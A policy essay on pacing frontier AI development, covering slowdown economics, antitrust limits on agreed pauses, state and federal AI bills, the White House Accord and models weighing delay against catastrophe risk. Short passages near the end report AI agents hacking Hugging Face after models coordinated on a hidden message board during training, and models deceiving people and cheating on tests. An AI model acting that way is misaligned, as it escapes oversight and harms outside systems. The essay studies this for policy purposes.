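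The leader gives up much less by slowing down than by stopping. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research would be 13% as fast as the leader's at the same capability. The leader could therefore cut capability research from 50% of its compute to about 0.9% and still not be overtaken, although the follower would get very close. The leader could use the spare chips to serve customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, the compute for customers rises 2.7-fold, which would be valuable to a company that cannot meet demand.

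A country that slows down alone can also make things more dangerous. Gan tests a rule like Amodei's waiting period, under which research must use an older model. The rule lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 68%. But if a foreign follower keeps racing, the total risk rises from 80% to 87%, because the leader slows down most near the end, when both countries have dangerous models. This makes the international part of Amodei's plan more important than its place in his order of steps might suggest.

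### If everyone stops, or only the largest do

NPR's critics have a better case against a freeze that covers everyone. It would preserve the ranking of models and prevent newcomers from entering with a better one. In the Cournot model with S = 100 and F = 4, four firms each earn 4 before fixed costs, just enough to pay for training. If a freeze spared firms from training new models and facing new competitors, each would keep the whole 4, though price competition could erode this profit.

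The leading developers therefore have a commercial reason to support a freeze, whatever they think about safety. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. According to Parekh (2026) in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him within a day. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia had spoken against slowing down. A wish to lock in first place cannot explain all of the support, though, because xAI was not leading.

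A limit on the size of training runs would help smaller developers and make capability more dispersed. Suppose the limit equals the leader's latest run, and a follower can afford a run one tenth as large. If the follower's compute quadruples each year, it reaches the limit after 20 months. Until then, it improves through compute and algorithms, while the leader improves only through algorithms. If better algorithms halve training costs every eight months, the leader improves at about 43% of its former pace.

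Other designs have smaller effects. If every developer can use at most 15% of its compute for capability research, one with ten times as much compute as another can still do ten times as much research. A waiting period slows the fastest developer most. With a 60-day wait, two developers that would have grown at rates of 4 and 2 instead grow at 2.6 and 1.55, so the faster one grows 1.7 times as fast as the other rather than twice as fast. But if only Anthropic waits, and it releases a model during its 14-day wait, rivals could use the model in their research before Anthropic does.

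A universal freeze would preserve developers' relative positions only until it ended. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that a developer whose compute keeps growing during a pause resumes with more of it and passes later milestones faster. Over two years, a developer whose compute grew fourfold annually would have 16 times as much, and one whose compute grew fivefold would have 25 times as much, so the second would gain 56% on the first without training anything. As in a bust, Google and Meta could keep buying chips more easily than OpenAI and Anthropic. A start-up with no customers would have little reason to buy any, since it could not use them for training.

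## How competition law and safety rules change the number of developers

A developer can slow down alone without breaking competition law, but rivals that agree to slow down together might break it, because their customers would get worse products than competition would have given them. Governments could lawfully require the same slowdown, but their rules might also keep new developers out.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

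Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids rivals to make agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output as illegal per se, without considering the benefits. A promise not to train better models looks a lot like a restriction of output, so developers that made one might lose in court without getting to argue that it reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

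Felstead applies this to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until they have adequate precautions. The legal risk depends on what makes the others stop.

| Version | What makes the others stop | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
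| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | Considerable, and possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with the same auditor | Uncertain |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None |

The mutual auditor is the hardest case. One company's failed test would still stop another's work, but an independent auditor with objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. Courts have sometimes done so when they had little experience of an arrangement, or when a product could not exist without cooperation, as when sports teams agree on the rules of the game. AI developers could fairly argue that courts have never dealt with a safety pause, but they already sell their products without one, so it would be harder to argue that the products depend on it.

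OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with another project that is close to AGI and to help it instead. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but helping would presumably require an agreement with the rival, which might raise problems under competition law.

### Joint safety work that is probably lawful

Felstead expects most other cooperation on safety to survive a legal challenge, including developers testing each other's models, reporting incidents to each other and building models for use in safety tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Several developers also share information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

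Competition law makes it risky for AI developers to share commercial information, such as prices, release dates and details of unreleased models. This complicates efforts to coordinate the pace of development, which work better when developers can quickly see what their rivals are doing. An outside evaluator could check unreleased models and launch plans without passing the details on to rivals.

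American law already gives joint research some protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts must apply the rule of reason to research ventures set up by contract. Partners that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The act does not protect agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so it probably doesn't cover a pause. Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger and are transparent, temporary and open to review. Another model is a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaching competition law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for risks from frontier models.

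Until December 2024, official guidelines also described "safety zones" for cooperation that was very unlikely to harm competition. Partners could qualify if their combined market share was no more than 20% or, for research, if at least three independent rivals were doing comparable work. If the market is defined as the five largest American developers and measured by compute, no two of them would have passed the market-share test, since even the smallest two hold 26%. Two could have passed the research test, because three others would remain, but three could not. The guidelines were therefore most lenient toward cooperation among a few developers, whereas pacing works best when nearly all of them take part.

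The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew those guidelines and are now developing new ones, according to the law firm note *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*.

### The lawsuit and the waiver

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, who supported the plan, replied that developers could begin without an exemption or new laws.

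Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that an agreed slowdown makes subscriptions less valuable. They mainly cite public statements from the day of Amodei's essay, when Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, agreed with him. Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) adds that they cite the July letter *Pacing the Frontier*. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption.

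Public support for an essay seems weak evidence of a conspiracy, since nobody promised to train at a particular speed or stop on a particular date. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat rivals' similar behaviour as illegal when the rivals had no agreement. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its own training run looks like the kind of choice the essay's supporters accept. But lawsuits are expensive even for companies that win, and fear of them may discourage lawful cooperation too.

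The case also shows why a waiver from the Justice Department might not be enough. Even if the department says it won't prosecute, private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still sue, so full protection would take an act of Congress. State attorneys general are becoming more independent of Washington in competition cases, according to PYMNTS's *States Put Big Tech’s AI Advantage Under New Scrutiny*.

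President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, had already accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that Anthropic could easily follow and smaller competitors could not. Sacks also opposed creating any federal AI regulator, which he called "a DMV for AI" after the state offices that license drivers. He warned that models would queue for approval while China faced no such delay (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Sacks has called AI "too powerful to centralize", so he seems unlikely to welcome special permission for the largest developers to coordinate.

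Critics of corporate power also objected. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They propose their own structure for safety talks, evidently without the exemption, to serve "until real leadership arrives in Washington".

According to Felstead's analysis, developers can probably test models together and report incidents under existing law, but speed limits are the legally risky part of Amodei's plan. A waiver that covered only conversations would add little, while one that covered agreed speed limits would be much broader than "narrow" suggests.

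In September, 26 attorneys general, from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa, asked Congress to regulate AI directly. Oklahoma's Republican attorney general was among them. They called for expert federal oversight of safety testing, government-led responses to incidents and international cooperation on pacing, and they asked Congress to leave state AI laws in force (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans*, 2026). They also asked for safeguards against anticompetitive behaviour, and doubted that developers' incentives would make them act quickly or effectively enough (Connecticut Daily Intel, *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026). Their approach avoids the antitrust problem because a developer that slows down to obey the law is not agreeing with its rivals to do so.

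### Whether the leader should write the rules

In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Axios's *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse him of using strict rules to lock in Anthropic's dominance.

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. Under them, the government would require rivals to do testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can restrain a company without government power behind them. Banks accept resident supervisors because the law requires it. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the engineers beside them may apply for jobs at the company. If they earn as much as the engineers, the money may come from Anthropic investors. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that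 audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

In August, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised him on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. He pointed out that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue, low training costs or less capable models.

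This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to shut out start-ups, but not to Karpf's argument, which also applies to rivals as large as Anthropic. OpenAI and SpaceXAI would get no exemption and might have to change more than Anthropic would.

A confidential bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress complicates both criticisms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and some state laws would no longer apply. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws. A company that wanted to hurt its rivals with strict rules would be unlikely to propose this. But the bill supports Karpf's broader point that a company shouldn't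 design its own supervision.

### What compliance costs do to entry

A fixed cost of following safety rules burdens small firms most. If complying costs $20 million a year in staff, tests and audits, a rule that covers every developer would charge small ones as much as large ones, while a rule that exempts developers earning less than $500 million would spare the small ones that cost.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, with the exemption |
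|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | 0% |
| $400 million | 5% | 0% |
| $1 billion | 2% | 2% |
| $68 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The last row is Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. Without the exemption, the rule could ruin the smallest developer but would barely affect Anthropic.

Thresholds can also discourage growth. If a developer keeps 20% of its revenue as profit, it makes $100 million just below the threshold and $80 million just above it. Its profit doesn't return to $100 million until revenue reaches $600 million. A slow-growing company might prefer to stay below the threshold, but one that grew as fast as Anthropic did in 2025 would go from $500 million to $600 million in about a month.

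An added cost of $20 million would barely affect the number of developers at the frontier. Goldstein and Salib put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, so an extra $20 million would raise it by 2%. In the Cournot model of entry, where n is the number of firms, a 2% rise in fixed costs lowers n + 1 by about 1%. A market with room for four firms would still have room for four, unless the fourth was only just breaking even.

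Waiting for approval can cost a developer much more than the paperwork. Suppose a model would earn $300 million over six months before rivals overtook it. If its developer waits two months longer for approval than its rivals do, it loses roughly $100 million, or five times the annual compliance cost in the example. If everyone waits equally long, the loss is much smaller because rivals' better models also arrive later. A regulator that wants to avoid favouring large companies should therefore check whether newcomers wait longer than established developers.

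Kahn thinks Sacks exaggerates the danger of regulatory capture. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they must follow food safety and labour rules that large chains probably find easier to comply with. The comparison works better for companies that build AI applications than for frontier developers, since few people can afford to start a rival to OpenAI.

### State laws and federal bills

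Perkins Coie (2026) describes California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, as imposing transparency and governance requirements on developers of advanced AI. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish similar frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours.

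The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter. A fine of that size would not drive a leading developer out of the market, and it may not deter one from violating the act.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. These audits will probably cost more than publishing a framework, but the developers that must pay for them already spend billions, so the law seems unlikely to reduce their number.

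SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers that earn more than $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Revenue is a convenient threshold because it shows who can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of danger. xAI presumably earned far less than $500 million when it had a model among the top three, 17 months after its founding. GPT-6 Astra used about nine times as much training compute as the threshold, and Switzerland's Apertus used about a sixteenth as much. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given capability every eight months, matching a model at today's threshold will take only an eighth as much compute in two years. Legislators would have to lower the compute threshold to keep covering such models, which would bring in smaller developers.

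Three major federal proposals were before Congress or in draft in early December, as Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in what else they would require:

- **FRONTIER Act.** It would set no binding federal safety standards.
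- **MONITOR Act.** Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act.** Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

The MONITOR Act seems most likely to cause the unequal delays described above, because new developers would have to learn an approval process that established ones already knew. The SAFE AI Act would let the government impose a speed limit without an antitrust waiver. Its liability rules might favour small developers in an unhelpful way, since a company with few assets has little to lose in a lawsuit and may take more risks.

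### The White House Accord

The Trump administration chose voluntary promises instead. The leaders who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that their companies are supposed to set up:

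1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including its ability to help with cyber, biological and chemical attacks. They should also stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

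The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duties. It does not rule out later laws. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The accord doesn't restrict who can develop AI, so it has no direct effect on the number of developers. The meetings could affect it indirectly if Congress later turned the signatories' standards into law, because newcomers would then have to follow rules that their largest competitors had written. A requirement for an independent board committee, for example, would be easy for Google to meet but harder for a start-up with three directors.

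Trump's signature does not make everything the companies discuss lawful. Common testing standards would probably be lawful under the rule of reason. But if the companies used the meetings to agree on a slower pace, they could not claim that a law had required it.

### Current investigations

Competition authorities are mostly looking at the companies that supply and distribute AI. The FTC is reportedly investigating Arm, which creates the basic designs for many processors and now competes in data-centre chips itself (Bologa, 2026, *AI Antitrust*). The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, could tie those developers to Nvidia's chips and software.

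European regulators are also scrutinising Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face open to other companies' chips, and ten civil society organisations have asked for a full investigation. The European Union would not normally review Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, because it usually reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in EU revenue. Hugging Face's revenue is only about $150 million worldwide. Nvidia has challenged an earlier EU review of its purchase of Run:ai, which was also below the threshold, and the European Court of Justice is due to rule in December.

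These cases matter most to developers behind the frontier. Many smaller developers find and publish models on Hugging Face, which does not itself compete at the frontier. If Nvidia made the site less useful with rival chips, those developers would have fewer ways to save money on compute.

### Breaking up or separating companies

A break-up is the most direct way to add frontier developers. Suppose a court divided OpenAI into two companies with equal compute. Each could keep a copy of every model, since copying costs almost nothing, and each would still have more compute than SpaceXAI. The HHI for compute among the largest American developers would fall from about 2,200 to about 1,800. By the earlier formula for lag, each half would eventually be about three and a half months behind where an undivided OpenAI would have been.

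The two halves of a broken-up company would start exactly equal, and in Armstrong's model two equal leaders that know each other's capabilities take no precautions. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also predicts less caution after a break-up. A break-up would make it harder for one company to seize power, but it might also make the race more dangerous, at least until one half pulled ahead.

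If Google had to spin off DeepMind, the number of frontier developers would stay the same at first. Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, worries that a dominant cloud provider could favour its own AI products with better prices or access to compute. A cloud company without its own models would have less reason to do this, which could help new developers enter. But DeepMind would lose access to Google's profits, which could support it through a bust, and might eventually need a rescuer.

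Competition authorities can keep the number of AI developers from falling by blocking mergers. If market share is measured by compute among the five largest American developers, a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration, by about 1,100 points, well above the 100-point threshold in the US merger guidelines. Authorities can more easily miss smaller deals, especially those that are not conventional takeovers, such as Microsoft's deal with Inflection.

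## How many fast developers compare with a pause

Competition authorities can keep several developers in the market, but that doesn't settle whether those developers should go fast, go slowly or stop for a while. Supporters of many fast developers expect mistakes to be small enough for rivals, customers and governments to correct, while supporters of a pause fear a mistake that nobody could correct and want time to prevent it. Most of the disagreement is about four questions.

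| Question | Answer that favours many fast developers | Answer that favours a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Does time before stronger models buy safety? | Little, because researchers need the stronger models to learn from | A lot, because safety research can catch up |
| What does delay cost? | Many lives that advanced AI would have saved | Benefits that arrive somewhat later |
| Would rivals comply? | No, so less careful developers would take the lead | Yes, if inspectors can check |
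| Can developers correct one another's failures? | Yes, before the damage spreads | No, because the worst failures are too fast or permanent |

### The break-even rule

A delay is worth it when

Δp × V > B

Here Δp is the fall in the probability of catastrophe, V is the value of a future without one, and B is the value of what people lose by waiting, including any harm the delay causes.

Suppose launching superintelligence today had a 20% risk of killing everyone, and waiting a year would cut this to 19%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes people alive now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left.

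For people alive now, the one-point fall in risk adds an expected 14 years of life each (1% of 1,400). But about 2.5% of them would die during the wait, each losing an expected 1,120 years (80% of 1,400). That averages 28 years lost per person, or 27 after subtracting the extra year of ordinary life, which is nearly twice the 14 years gained.

The conclusion reverses if future generations also count. Suppose that, barring a catastrophe, 100 more people will eventually be born for each person alive today, and that they will live equally long.

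| Who counts | Value at stake, per person alive today | Gain from a one-point fall in risk | Loss from waiting a year | Break-even fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 1,400 years | 14 years | 27 years | 1.9 points |
| Future generations as well | 141,400 years | 1,414 years | 27 years | 0.02 points |

The answer also depends on empirical assumptions, not only on ethics. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even for people alive now falls to about 0.3 points, and the delay is worth it for them too. For someone who counts future generations, a delay is harder to justify if it prolongs other dangers. A 0.1% chance per year that something else ends humanity would raise that person's break-even from 0.02 to about 0.1 points. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed this background danger against the risk from AI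 and was surprised how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few percent.

### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk economic growth could justify. Suppose another year of using AI raises consumption by a share g and carries a risk δ of extinction. Using it is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at $40,000, so v is about 6. If AI raises growth to 10% a year, it is worth using at a risk of 1% a year but not at 2%.

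As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, so v rises, and at a 1% annual risk of extinction they should stop once it reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how much they value extra wealth. If every doubling of consumption adds equally to wellbeing, they should continue for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If extra wealth loses its value faster, so that wellbeing has a ceiling, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

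In a second version of the model, society takes on all the risk at once, when it adopts AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. The parameter γ measures how fast extra wealth loses its value.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, but longer lives justify a much larger one. This is because a lower death rate and a risk of extinction both affect people's chance of being alive, so wealth doesn't reduce the value of one relative to the other.

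With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI doesn't extend lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate, because so many later generations would live longer.

That result is a poor argument against a short pause. Jones compares using AI with never using it, but later generations would still get longer lives if AI arrived a few years late. Jones acknowledges that waiting until the risk is lower may be best. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) added pauses to the model. After fixing an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that some pauses were worthwhile.

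### How long to wait

Bostrom starts with the same choice between launching superintelligence and never launching it. He calculates that launching gives people a longer life expectancy if the risk of universal death is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since 170,000 people already die every day. Amodei feels the harm of delay personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

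The 97% figure assumes that a 97% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 97% of people. As Jones notes, many people think extinction is worse. Bostrom also leaves future generations out of this analysis. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's paper accelerationist and finds that position abhorrent.

But Bostrom's own formula often recommends waiting. If safety work reduces the initial risk p₀ at a continuous rate r, the best delay is

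t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No delay | No delay | 1.6 years | 1.0 year |
| 25% | No delay | 2.8 years | 2.9 years | 1.4 years |
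| 75% | 7.9 years | 13.2 years | 4.5 years | 1.9 years |

The delay is longest when safety progress is neither slow nor very fast, because slow progress makes waiting less rewarding and very fast progress finishes the work soon. In other versions of the model, caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the delay, and expecting a much better life after superintelligence shortens it.

Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then study the real system and use it to help with safety work. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Tests would help decide when to end the pause, but they might be crude. In his model, a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe passes any one test 80% of the time.

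The kind of pause Bostrom finds relatively attractive needs a leader far enough ahead to wait. That leader could use its lead to take precautions without any new regulator, and the pause would end when a rival caught up. Many fast developers with similar models would have almost no lead to use, so they would have to agree on a pause just when the reward for breaking it was greatest.

### How much safety a month buys

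*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats the productivity of safety research as the main unknown. In Gan's model, the value of pausing for a month is

value = mA − w

Here A is the danger still ahead, m is the fraction of that danger that a month of safety research removes, and w is the danger of keeping the current model in use for that month.

Gan's example is an 18-month takeoff with a 75% risk of catastrophe, which corresponds to A = 1.386. With m = 0.086 and w = 0.002, a month's pause at the start removes 0.117, or about 8% of the danger. The value of pausing turns negative near month 16, when the model in use is already dangerous and little danger remains to prevent. A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed compute spent on safety research, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%.

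If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and waiting only adds danger. Nobody has measured m. Gan derived it from the AI Futures Project's judgment that stricter safety rules could cut the risk from 75% to 40%, so the model's results depend on that judgment and are not evidence for it.

In Gan's main case, the best time to start a pause is as soon as AI fully automates software engineering. If safety research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best time moves to month 9. Pausing then leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for pausing at once. The late pause Bostrom prefers therefore helps little in this example, and waiting too long could be disastrous.

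A regulator might want to promise both a limit on monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year. In Gan's example, no policy can guarantee both unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed. At 69%, a policy can guarantee both by having the developer spend a year entirely on safety, then repeat its planned development using a smaller share of its larger stock of compute. This leaves an 8% risk, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first 30 months.

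Combining Gan's numbers with Bostrom's formula shows how much the two agree. Gan's m implies that the risk falls by about 64% a year. At that rate, and with a 75% initial risk, the best wait under Bostrom's formula is 3.4 years, even for the sake of people alive now. With a 10% initial risk that safety research is expected to cut by 10% a year, the best choice is not to wait at all. For people who care mainly about those alive today, the decision therefore depends on the estimates of risk and safety progress.

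### Whether developers can correct one another in time

Having many fast developers is safer if somebody notices a failure and fixes it before it becomes permanent. Suppose a serious failure becomes permanent after four months on average, while rivals and outside researchers need one month on average to find and fix it. If both happen at constant rates, the fix comes first in 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of cases. If faster AI progress shortens the four months to one, that share falls to 50%, unless AI speeds up the fixes as well.

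Adding developers increases both the number of people looking for failures and the number of failures. If five developers each have one serious failure a year and 80% are fixed in time, one failure a year is not fixed in time. With ten developers failing at the same rate, 90% would have to be fixed in time to keep that number at one.

Events at OpenAI in 2026 give some reason for doubt. For months during training, its models had access to what was in effect a shared message board. OpenAI detected this only after its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, as Mowshowitz describes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Competition didn't help, because rivals can't see into one another's training runs. Embedded evaluators could see into them, whether there were few developers or many. The damage was small enough to repair, so the case also gives some support to people who expect to learn from accidents.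 Amodei reports similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic.

### Why a pause might backfire

Belrose (2023) argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a pause would make AI more dangerous, because researchers learn to make AI safe by testing ideas on real models and correcting mistakes. A pause would have limited them to models like GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well. Belrose also says that before GPT-3, safety researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and produced theories that turned out to be of little use.

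This was a good objection to pausing in 2023, as Amodei also thinks, but it is weaker now that models can deceive people, cheat on tests and attack computers without being told to. Researchers have plenty to study for at least a year or two. A decade-long pause might bring the problem back, because researchers could run out of useful experiments on today's models.

Belrose also objects that if a pause stops training but not chip development, developers will have stockpiled much better hardware by the time it ends, and AI could suddenly leap ahead. Belrose expected performance per dollar to double every 2.5 years, which would make hardware 1.7 times as good after a two-year pause and 16 times as good after ten years. Because developers also buy more chips, their compute could grow 16-fold in only two years.

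Gan finds that a leap is not always harmful. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk by almost five percentage points even if nobody learns anything, because the developer later spends less time with each dangerous model. This result assumes that the danger of each advance doesn't depend on its speed. Belrose assumes that fast advances are more dangerous because they leave less time to correct mistakes, which seems the safer assumption for planning.

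Limits on chips and research, as in the treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted at MIRI, would reduce the problem. So would gradually raising the permitted size of training runs after the pause. Belrose replies that governments would probably handle the end of a pause badly.

Belrose also expects less careful developers to get ahead. Researchers who care least about safety would move to countries without a pause, or work in secret on rented foreign chips. The short American lead over China makes this a serious objection to a long national pause. An international pause would avoid much of this problem, but Belrose thinks countries would refuse to join or cheat, because advanced AI will be far more useful than the chemical weapons they have agreed to ban. China does not appear determined to race to superintelligence, which makes an agreement somewhat more plausible. IFP, an American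 think tank, recommends that the American and Chinese governments use their existing talks on AI to develop joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them.

Belrose worries about even a successful global pause, since the institutions that enforced it might become a permanent tyranny. The pause might also never end. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, notes that some moratoriums end quickly, as the 1974 one on recombinant DNA did, while others become indefinite bans. Bostrom adds that whoever is in charge might always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting. Supporters of a pause can point out that governments control nuclear material without a global dictatorship, but policing research would be more intrusive than guarding uranium or counting chips, so the fear of abuse is reasonable. An expiry date would limit that danger, but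 might end the pause before the safety work was done.

### Middle courses

Many developers could all keep working but more slowly. This depends on most of the same assumptions as a pause. Safety research must make good use of the time, and a common rule must cover every developer near the frontier, including foreign ones. The AI Futures Project's Plan A takes this approach and, as Axios reported, would also require more transparency from developers.

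One option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, as Gan describes it, would limit each company to a 1% monthly risk of existential catastrophe. If three companies stayed at that limit for 18 months, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or 42%. With ten companies, it would be 84%. A regulator that wanted to allow many developers would have to cap the total risk and divide it among them. Each new developer would then reduce the others' allowances, which would give existing developers another reason to oppose newcomers.

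Developers could also do more safety research without delaying capability, by using compute that would otherwise serve customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan estimates that this could cut a 75% risk to 51%, or a 25% risk to 14%. Customers would lose about 11.5% of the value of AI services during the takeoff. Rivals should find this easier to accept than a pause, because it wouldn't delay anyone's next model. But the calculation covers a single developer. Competing developers would lose revenue they need for chips, and might label capability research as safety work.

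Another middle course would speed up defensive uses of AI and limit only the most dangerous training, so that many developers could work freely below the limit. This assumes that regulators can identify dangerous training in advance and enforce the limit, and that defences will work against any threats that arise below it. Better vaccines and software security would help against misuse but might do little against a superintelligence that had escaped control, so the limit would have to prevent such an escape.

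Medical uses of existing AI would also reduce the number of people who die during a pause. In the first example, halving the ordinary death rate would lower the break-even for people alive now from 1.9 points to 0.9. People who want a pause therefore have a good reason to support fast progress in medical AI, as long as it doesn't require training more dangerous general models.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes avoiding heavy regulation for now while building up the government's ability to regulate later. This approach keeps the benefits of fast progress and loses little if the danger turns out to be small. It depends on governments getting a clear warning and acting in time. Warnings can come late, as METR's warning about Anthropic's models did, and a delay of even a few months matters in an 18-month takeoff.
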